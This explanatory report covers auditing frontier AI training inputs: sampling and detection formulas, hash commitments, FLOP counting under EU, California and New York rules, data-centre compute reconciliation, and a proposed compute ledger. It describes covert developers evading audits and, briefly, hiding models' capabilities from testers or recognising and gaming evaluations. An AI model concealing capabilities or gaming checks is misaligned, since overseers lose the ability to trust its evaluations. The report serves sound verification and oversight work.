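# Auditing the Data and Compute Inputs of Frontier AI Training Runs: Sampling, Compliance Measures and Reporting

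## What a training run consumes and what an auditor can check

A frontier training run produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. Thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the model's numerical weights as they process a very large body of text and other data. An audit of the run's inputs is an outside check on what the developer reports about those chips and that data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. The paper gives a training compute figure as an example of a claim to verify, and most work on inputs is verification in this sense.

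The developer runs the training and makes claims about it, and the auditor checks those claims. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls them the Prover and the Verifier, as does much of the technical literature. He considers both a government overseeing domestic companies and states or an international body checking on other states.

### The inputs of one run

Frontier AI companies disclose little about their training inputs. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI, however, published the data, code, intermediate weights and logs for Olmo 3, a family of language models much smaller than those companies' flagship models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes the training of the version with 32 billion weights in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

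The institute set aside a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before it answers, so the cluster could have supplied at most 1.38 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). Pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 more on all 1,024, or roughly 0.98 million chip-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the same stage at about 1.05 million. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens (word fragments) per second per chip, it would have needed only 0.78 million without crashes or stalls. The highest of these three pretraining figures is about a third above the lowest, even though nobody here has a motive to mislead.

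Pretraining consumed 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. The institute had cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens and built a mix of 5.93 trillion from it, repeating some material and leaving some out. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a list of collected data to establish what went into the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the mix's size as 23.7 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives. Two shorter stages followed. The institute first did two parallel midtraining runs, each on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and merged the resulting weights. It then trained on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents.

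Commercial developers may also train on text licensed from publishers and on their own users' conversations. Some of the evidence for such data is outside the corpus, in contracts and consent records.

Models also write training data for other models. Morrison and colleagues report about 4.9 million GPU-hours of this synthetic data generation on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD chips. An hour on one of those chips does not equal an hour on an H100, and the researchers count the two separately. The location matters as much to an auditor as the conversion rate, because a visit to the training cluster in Texas would not have covered this work.

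In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the developer supplies an environment (tasks, and the software in which the model attempts them) and a grader. The model writes attempts, the grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For the 32-billion-weight Think model, these attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to that variant. Much of the data at this stage is therefore created during the run. An auditor needs the tasks, the grader's code and the logged attempts, because training on the same tasks with a different grader can produce a different model.

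Experimentation uses much more compute than the final runs. Morrison and colleagues count 8.34 million GPU-hours on the training cluster for the whole Olmo 3 family. Final runs took 1.49 million, while trials, tuning and failed runs took 6.85 million, or 82%. They also cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that final runs made up 10–23% of research and development compute spending at three major AI companies. The parties need to agree whether a claim covers the final run or the whole effort before anyone starts counting, because the choice can change the figure fivefold.

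### Amounts, composition and absence

Claims about these inputs concern an amount, a composition or an absence.

An auditor can check a claim about the amount of compute, such as "the run used under 10^26 FLOP", against an independent measurement. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, the unit of training compute, and some laws set a threshold at 10^26. An error of a few per cent matters only when the total is near that limit. For a claim about the composition of the data, such as "a tenth of the tokens are licensed", a modest random sample gives a good estimate. If the true share is 10%, a random sample of 1,000 units will show a share between 8% and 12% about 95% of the time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute and the provenance of training data among the properties that outsiders can verify today or in the near future.

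Claims of absence, such as "the data contain no test questions" and "there was no undeclared run", matter in practice. Ettinger and colleagues point to research in which the training data contained the evaluation itself, so reinforcement learning worked as well with spurious rewards as with true ones. Anyone who trusted the test scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method. For their own experiments of this type, Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning tasks and the earlier training data.

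Absence is the hardest of these claims to establish because one counterexample refutes it, and however many units an auditor finds clean, the unchecked ones could still contain a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats a rule on 90% of a model's training data as within reach of its methods, but not necessarily the same rule on 100%, since a developer could break the 100% rule with very little computation. According to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), an auditor whose check uses much less computation than the training run will almost certainly miss a difference of only a few data points between the declared and true datasets.

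The other reason is that the violation may not be in the records. An undeclared run has no entry in the workload ledger, the developer's record of every job on its chips. Shavit therefore proposes to show that a run did not happen partly by proving that enough other runs did to account for the chips' time. This works better for large violations than for small ones. A big run occupies thousands of chips for months, whereas a file of test questions takes up a few megabytes and can enter the corpus in an afternoon.

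### Honest mistakes and covert cheating

An honest developer still makes errors, such as counting a restarted job twice, mislabeling a dataset, or reporting only final runs when asked about all runs. These errors are unrelated to where the auditor will look, and the developer has good reason to help correct them.

The technical papers mostly assume a developer that will cheat if it expects to get away with it. Shavit, and Choi and colleagues, both call this a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that would gain by breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a developer studies the audit and puts the violation where detection is least likely, so Baker and colleagues rate a verification system by its weakest part, not by its average. They also distinguish false declarations from accurate ones that disclose a violation. For instance, a developer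 might openly list a dataset with prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody reads the list closely. The auditor therefore has to check that the declaration is accurate and, separately, that what it describes is allowed.

The assumption leaves out developers that do not care about being discovered. An audit cannot stop them, although Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt in itself, as in financial audits.

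Current audit practice is probably of limited use against a covert adversary. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Samples, commitments and the detection formula

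An auditor cannot examine every chip or document, so the audit starts with a sampling frame, a complete list of the units the auditor could select. These may be the chips in a data centre, the jobs in the workload ledger or the documents in a corpus. In a simple random sample, every unit on the list has the same chance of selection, and the developer cannot predict which ones the auditor will select. The list must be complete because a job missing from it cannot be selected, however large the sample.

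A commitment also prevents the developer from altering a unit after learning that the auditor has drawn it. Before the draw, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of its records, a short string that in practice only those exact records could produce. It gives the auditor only the hash, so the records stay secret. When the auditor later asks for an item, the developer reveals it and the auditor recomputes the hash, which would differ if even one character had changed. Shavit applies the same idea to chips. Their built-in software would pause them at random moments, hash the part of the model in memory and store the result, and the developer would later have to produce weights that match. The moments must be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load weights that reveal no violation just beforehand.

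Committing to a hash of the ledger makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't show that the ledger was accurate when it was hashed. An auditor can find out whether it was false only by comparing it with something outside the ledger.

How many units must the auditor draw? Suppose a share p of the units in the frame is defective. One random draw misses the defect with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one defective unit is therefore

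P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting P to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p this is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. If 1% of units have a defect, an auditor needs about 300 draws.

| Share of defective units | Draws for 50% detection | Draws for 95% detection | Draws for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
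| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The formula does not depend on the size of the frame, so for a contaminant that makes up a given share of the corpus, 300 draws are as likely to detect it among a billion documents as among a million. In a small frame, if the auditor never draws the same unit twice, detection is somewhat more likely than the formula gives. The last row of the table shows how hard it is to establish absence by sampling. Three hundred clean draws are good evidence that a contaminant makes up less than 1% of a corpus, but almost no evidence that it is missing altogether.

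The probability p that a random draw hits a given job depends on the unit being sampled. Pretraining the large Olmo 3 model took about an eighth of the family's 8.34 million GPU-hours, so an auditor who samples GPU-hours at random would have a 95% chance of hitting that job within 23 draws. If the auditor instead sampled jobs from a ledger of, say, 5,000, the same chance would require checking 4,750 of them.

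The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every defective unit drawn. If the test detects only half of the defective units sampled, the effective p halves and the number of draws required doubles. Shavit's equation for chip inspections has the same form, but replaces p with the share of chips that took part in the forbidden run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved an incriminating snapshot.

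Tests can also produce false positives, which are alarms over compliant units. When an auditor re-runs a piece of training, small irregularities in the hardware keep the result from matching the original exactly, so the auditor must decide how much deviation to accept (the tolerance). Choi and colleagues note that a strict tolerance flags honest work and a lax one lets forgeries through. With a false-positive rate of 1% per unit, 300 draws from an honest developer produce three false alarms on average and, by the detection formula, at least one in 95% of audits. An alarm can therefore only open an inquiry, and the auditor needs a slower, more exact test to follow it up.

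### Why audit inputs when the model itself can be tested

Auditing the inputs to training can reveal things that tests of the finished model miss, although such tests look like the more direct way to learn whether a model is dangerous. Choi and colleagues argue that developers can hide a model's capabilities from outside testers, and that an auditor who knows the training data can choose better tests. If the data contains many texts on writing cyber-exploits, for example, the auditor can test for that skill. Baker and colleagues add that checks on public products reveal nothing about systems a developer runs only in-house, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and doctor the answers. Input audits can also help answer questions about a model's history, such as whether it is open to misuse because somebody trained its safeguards away or because they never worked. They can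 also start before training ends. In Shavit's scheme, an auditor who inspects chips on a rolling basis, with the alert threshold set at a fraction of the permitted compute, could catch a forbidden run before it finishes.

Verifying the inputs to a training run does not establish what the model will do. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that extrapolations from training compute could not yet reliably predict a model's capabilities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier systems inadequate for verification to other parties. Baker and colleagues write that even if an auditor fully verifies that a model took fewer than X operations to train, the limit may not address the concern that led to it. A rule can cover both training inputs and capabilities. In one of Shavit's examples, a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement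 learning on writing code may not be trained beyond a set score on named benchmarks. To enforce this rule, an auditor must check the training record and test the model.

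## Counting the compute of a training run

An auditor can estimate a training run's compute from the model and its data, or from the chips. The two methods use different records, so each can serve as a check on the other.

### From the model and from the chips

The first method counts the arithmetic that the model requires. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter (another word for a weight) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as much. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

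C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a model trained for 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, P is the number of active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. An auditor who used the total number of parameters could overstate the compute several times over.

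The second method counts what the chips did:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, U the utilisation (the average share of that peak that the chips reach) and L the duration of the run in seconds. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

An example run trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It uses 25,000 chips for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation.

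- From the model: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- From the chips: 25,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

### What a gap between the two figures means

The chip-based figure is 8% higher, which is unremarkable. The two would agree exactly if utilisation had been 37%. However, the comparison only helps the auditor if the utilisation figure comes from a source other than the token count, such as the chips' own counters. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing 6 × P × D by what the chips could have done at peak speed. If a developer uses that result to calculate the chip-based figure, the two figures will match whatever number of tokens it declared.

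Now suppose the developer declares 8 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. The model-based figure falls to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the European threshold of 10^25, but the chips would then have run at 15% of their peak for a month. The reason may be innocent, such as repeated crashes, but the developer has to give it and show the logs. If the model-based figure is higher than the chip-based one, the auditor should look for undeclared chips, perhaps at a second site, or for a mistake about the parameters or the number format.

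The published figures for Olmo 3 show how much utilisation depends on which hours are included. By the first formula, pretraining the 32-billion-weight version took about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. At the reported speed, each H100 ran at about 38% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Averaged over all the chip-hours the stage occupied, including time lost to crashes and stalls, utilisation was 30%.

One of the European Commission's own examples would raise questions in such a cross-check. For a language model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission multiplies 370,000 H100 hours by an assumed utilisation of 50% and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The first formula would give the same result only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest number given for any other model in the annex. Utilisation may have been far below 50%, or the chips may have spent much of the time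 on other work, such as running a larger model to help train the small one.

Even when the figures agree closely, the remaining gap can be large enough to hide a violation. In the worked run, the 8% gap is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model almost twice. An auditor needs the company-wide ledger of jobs to find out whether undeclared work accounts for the gap.

### What to settle before counting

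Both formulas fit pretraining best. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the attempts it trains on, which takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If the developer trains on every attempt once, generation adds a third to the 6 FLOP of training, and if it discards most attempts, generation can account for most of the total. Chips usually run at much lower utilisation when generating text, so an auditor who applied the pretraining utilisation figure to these chip-hours would overestimate the compute.

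Failed and exploratory runs can change the total far more. If the run in the worked example made up 10–23% of its developer's research and development compute, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for final runs, the whole effort would use between 1.0 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That would put it above the 10^26 threshold of California and New York, although the final run alone is well under it.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The developer uses compute to train the teacher, to run it and to train the student. Counting only the student's training can make it look as if a capable model took very little compute to produce.

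Number formats matter because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second, so an auditor who applied the 16-bit peak to an 8-bit run would get about half the true figure. The parties also need a rule for whether to count recomputation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the compute from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8 without any additional learning.

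### Seven principles for a counting standard

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose rules for settling such questions in a way that developers cannot easily game:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the developer spends on developing the model.
2. Leave out what went into resources that others had already released openly and for free.
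3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical to obtain.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one is enough.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly, for example every quarter or half-year.

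Under the first principle, the count includes discarded branches, data preparation and teacher models. Casper and colleagues illustrate the need for this with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported direct development cost of under $6 million. Its development relied heavily on distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, but the reported figure did not include R1's training. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out recomputation and discarded branches. They argue that this would let developers move large parts of a project outside the count.

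To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then exempting it as a free open resource, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. Filtering child sexual abuse material out of the data is clearly safety work, but other work may both reduce risk and improve the model. For such work, they would require the developer to justify the exemption in its report. The sixth principle deals with substitution. A developer could stay below a single threshold by choosing between machine-written data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, and data written by people, which is expensive but takes none.

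The authors acknowledge that some grey areas will remain, such as basic research that later feeds into several models. The first principle also makes the auditor's work harder. One large final run leaves a clear trace on the hardware, but a thousand small experiments are hard to assign to a particular model, so the auditor would rely heavily on the developer's labels.

### The European Union's count

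The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for interpreting the EU's AI Act are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it because several of the smaller models it had used as references were non-commercial research models, which it did not consider representative.

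The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which gives its provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market) duties such as model evaluation and incident reporting. Providers must count cumulative compute toward this threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission generally wants them to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if the provider discarded some of that data. If a model generates 100 samples and the provider keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning should count, although the guidelines do not discuss them separately. If a provider merges the weights of several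 models, the compute used to train all of them counts.

The guidelines exempt compute that improved the model only through what people learned from it, which excludes most exploratory research and failed data experiments. They also exempt purely diagnostic tests, recomputation, the training of reward models (which score a model's answers) and the training of teacher models used in distillation. Because of this last exemption, the DeepSeek example would still show a low compute total under the European rules. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

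A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For the worked run, that threshold would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original's training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission concedes that few modifications reach this threshold today.

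Providers have to estimate their compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25, they should keep monitoring the total during training. A provider that has to notify the European Commission reports the figure to two significant digits and describes its method. It may use any method if, in its own best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

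That margin can leave it unclear whether a model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true amount could be anywhere between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The same uncertainty applies to any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that the margin moves the threshold. If an audit put the true amount at 1.04 × 10^25, the provider's estimate would have been acceptable, but the model would still be above the threshold. A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties can choose the lowest of several defensible assumptions about utilisation or discarded data. For reports in this range, an auditor should therefore examine the assumptions one by one, starting with those that lower the total most.

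### How California and New York count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses almost the same definition word for word. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later.

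In the 2025 text from the New York State Senate, a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, valued at average published cloud prices, whereas Casper and colleagues would make either threshold sufficient. The text also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of its own compute. The amendment signed in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation rule, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Cooley also points out that post-training can now push a model over the threshold when its pretraining did not.

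The two state definitions leave much more open than the European guidelines do.

| Does it count? | EU, for 10^25 | California and New York, for 10^26 | Seven principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating non-public synthetic data | Yes, with discarded samples | Not specified | Yes |
| Exploratory runs and discarded branches | No, if only people learned from them | Not specified | Yes |
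| Training the teacher in distillation | No | Not specified | Yes, unless it was free and open |
| Recomputation to save memory | No | Not specified | Yes |
| Error margin | 30% of the reported figure | Not specified | Regulators should set one |

A developer that operates in all three places may therefore need several totals for one model. An auditor should ask for the separate items so that it can calculate the total under any of the rules.

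Proposals for international agreements use a much wider range of limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers eight proposals, four of which name thresholds, and the outright bans in those four start at points ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four would prohibit the worked run, and the other two would require a licence or monitoring. One of the four would also separately ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, so an auditor would need to know where pretraining ends and post-training begins.

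### Training compute as a proxy for capability

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do and the risk it poses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a model below a fixed limit can do more each year. Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it use more compute for each one.

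*Beyond Training* (2026), following Pistillo and Villalobos, describes four ways to build a frontier-level model while staying below a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute when running the model. Counting rules can address much of the first three by including the compute behind the reused parts, but not the fourth, because that compute is not part of training.

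This last point is the strongest argument against relying on training compute alone. Brundage and colleagues likewise observe that reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use have become more important relative to pretraining. They instead define frontier AI by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The drawback is that a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can't get benchmark results until there is a model to test.

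Lowering the thresholds would not solve the problem either. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for harmful campaigns with that used by common academic and business workloads, and finds that limits low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt many of those workloads. The compute used for a single academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only as long as advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training could break the first condition by spreading one run over many small clusters. Regulators could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would be harder and more intrusive.

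Defenders of compute thresholds mostly make limited claims for them. Casper and colleagues quote Heim and Koessler, who argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, can be measured early, and can be verified by outsiders. *Beyond Training* still supports thresholds as a useful first screen at the training stage, but not as a way to govern what happens afterwards. The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy". Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

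*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found no consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. Some support them if governments implement them well, some reject them, and others would combine them with measures closer to the risk, such as evaluation results. According to the paper, compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor guide to risk, while data on how people use a model may be a better guide but is harder to obtain.

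In Europe, the practical complaint in 2026 was that the threshold covered too many models. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, based on an internal note, that the Commission's priorities included a review of the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but it would still miss capable models trained with less compute.

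California's law requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the definition will apply to them, how simple it is to use and whether outsiders can verify it. These aims can conflict with making compute a better proxy for capability. Counting the compute used for synthetic data, teacher models and reinforcement learning brings the total closer to what shaped the model's capabilities, but it also adds many smaller jobs, some at other sites, that an auditor has to find and check.

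## Reconciling declared compute with the capacity of the data centre

Even an exact count for one model leaves open what else the developer's chips were doing. To find out, an auditor can compare all the work the developer declares with all the work its chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, a verifier checks the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation. As a formula:

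unexplained compute = capacity − verified workloads − idle time

Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for uranium and plutonium. The auditor subtracts only workloads that have passed some check, because an invented job would reduce the remainder as much as a real one.

### A worked balance

Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, over 90 days (7.776 million seconds). At 40% utilisation, the chips deliver

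100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The balance is easier to keep in chip-hours, because the auditor then needs no utilisation figure. The same chips have 216 million chip-hours available in the period.

| Term | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 216 |
| Verified workloads | 201 |
| Idle time | 15 |
| Unexplained | 0 |

The entries add up exactly to the data centre's capacity, but each one is an estimate. If the combined error is 6% of capacity, up to 13 million chip-hours could have gone to other work. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or more than three quarters of the compute used in the 25,000-chip run in the previous section.

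Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the limit the auditor has to check and the size of the fleet. The table gives the largest error at which the balance could still rule out a hidden run of each size.

| Size of the hidden run | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 32% | 3.2% |
| 10^25 FLOP (European Union) | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 10^24 FLOP (strictest ban in the treaty proposals) | 0.32% | 0.03% |

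A longer period increases the gap, as a larger fleet does. Over a year, 6% of the example's compute is 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Reconciling more often makes the gap in each period smaller, but a run can continue from one period into the next, so the auditor has to carry each period's gap forward.

### The evidence for each term

The first source of evidence for capacity is a register that lists each chip's type, serial number, location and the date it entered service. The manufacturer's delivery notes and invoices are a second source. Honest errors in the register include listing chips as in service while they are still in their boxes, leaving retired chips on the list, and listing chips at both sites after a move.

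For rented chips, the cloud provider holds the records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's compute with the chip-based formula, add up all the customer's jobs and compare the total with the accelerator-hours on the bill. Providers would report the results twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, or to accredited auditors. Bills are useful evidence because customers have a reason to dispute overcharges. However, customers often pay for reserved chips even when they don't use them, so a bill is better evidence of the capacity rented than of the compute used.

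The main evidence for workloads is the log of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. It records which job held which chips and for how long, but not whether the chips were doing anything. Crashes and stalls took up about a fifth of the total hours in Olmo 3's pretraining. The parties have to agree whether such hours are work or idle time, or the hours may be counted twice or left out.

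The log also doesn't prove that a job was labelled correctly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a verifier re-run some of the declared workloads in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak them, but calls such a facility "a tall order".

Idle time is likely to be the term with the least evidence, because a chip that does nothing leaves few records. Maintenance tickets, the chips' activity counters and power readings can all help. The auditor should not accept an idle figure that the developer obtained by subtracting its logged jobs from its capacity, because the unexplained remainder would then be zero whatever the chips had done.

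### How the errors combine

Suppose the capacity figure could be off by 1% of total capacity, the workload figure by 3% and the idle figure by 2%. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel others, and the usual estimate of the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 3.7%

If all three errors increase the remainder, or all reduce it, they add up to 6%. A developer that wants to hide work will try to bias every error in its favour, so the auditor should use this sum against a covert adversary.

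Within a single term, independent errors partly cancel, so the percentage error in the total shrinks as the number of records grows. If a ledger has 10,000 jobs of equal size and each entry is off by about 10% in a random direction, the total is off by about 0.1% (10% / √10,000). Real jobs differ greatly in size, which weakens this effect. If one training run accounts for half of all chip-hours, a 10% error in that entry alone moves the total by 5%.

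A systematic error does not shrink as the ledger grows. If the logging software overstates every job by 3%, the total will also be 3% too high. The auditor can discover such an error only by measuring the same quantity in another way, for example by timing a few jobs with a separate clock or checking the register against the manufacturer's deliveries. An auditor with a limited budget will therefore often learn more from a second source of evidence than from a larger sample of the same logs.

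### Dean and Larsen's ledger

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their compute in a ledger and publish how they divide it up. Dean and Larsen want to make it possible to slow the development of more capable models by shifting compute to other uses, such as serving customers. Every entry in the ledger records GPU-hours, and entries for all four types of workload also record the chip type and time window. The other fields depend on the workload.

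| Workload | User | Content | Links to other activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents that it started, and the agent that started it |
| External inference | API key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | API key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and any AI R&D jobs it launched |
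| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript | Workloads that it monitors |

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, now start many jobs. The links are there so that an auditor can trace an experiment back through a chain of agents to the person or process that began it. The ledger omits transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their data. For these customers' traffic, the auditor can check how much compute the company used but not what the compute was for.

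The company next converts its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the ratios. These ratios depend on the number format used. By peak speed for 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's older A100 chip is worth 0.32 of an H100. If the H100 works with 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format that the A100 lacks, the ratio falls to 0.16. Suppose a company uses 100 H100-hours for research and 300 A100-hours to serve customers. Research then makes up 51% of its compute by the first ratio and 68% by the second. For the balance, the auditor can avoid this problem by reconciling each type of chip separately, in its own hours, but the published shares still depend on the ratios.

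The company then divides its workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities work, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports these activities. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many edge cases exist. In their view, the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has classified as non-capabilities work.

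Finally, the company estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips on standby, downtime and new racks that are not yet in use. In the example of a company that is not slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse and 4% to other R&D, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% is customer inference that feeds back into training, which brings the capabilities total to 66%. In the example with pacing, that total falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

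Compute figures could be used to check rules like those in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for external customers and at least 25% on safety research. Auditors would have extensive access inside the company. The paper expresses doubt that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows more and much of the work is a mixture of both. It proposes instead that companies be required to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so that competitors would share any capability gains. Checking whether a company has published its research is easier than judging the research's purpose. The paper acknowledges the drawback that a company may keep its best code and algorithms out of the safety work to avoid giving them away.

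### The 6% claim

Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to get around the audit. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for the strengthened audit, not an error rate measured at a company, and it does not apply to disclosures based on the baseline method alone.

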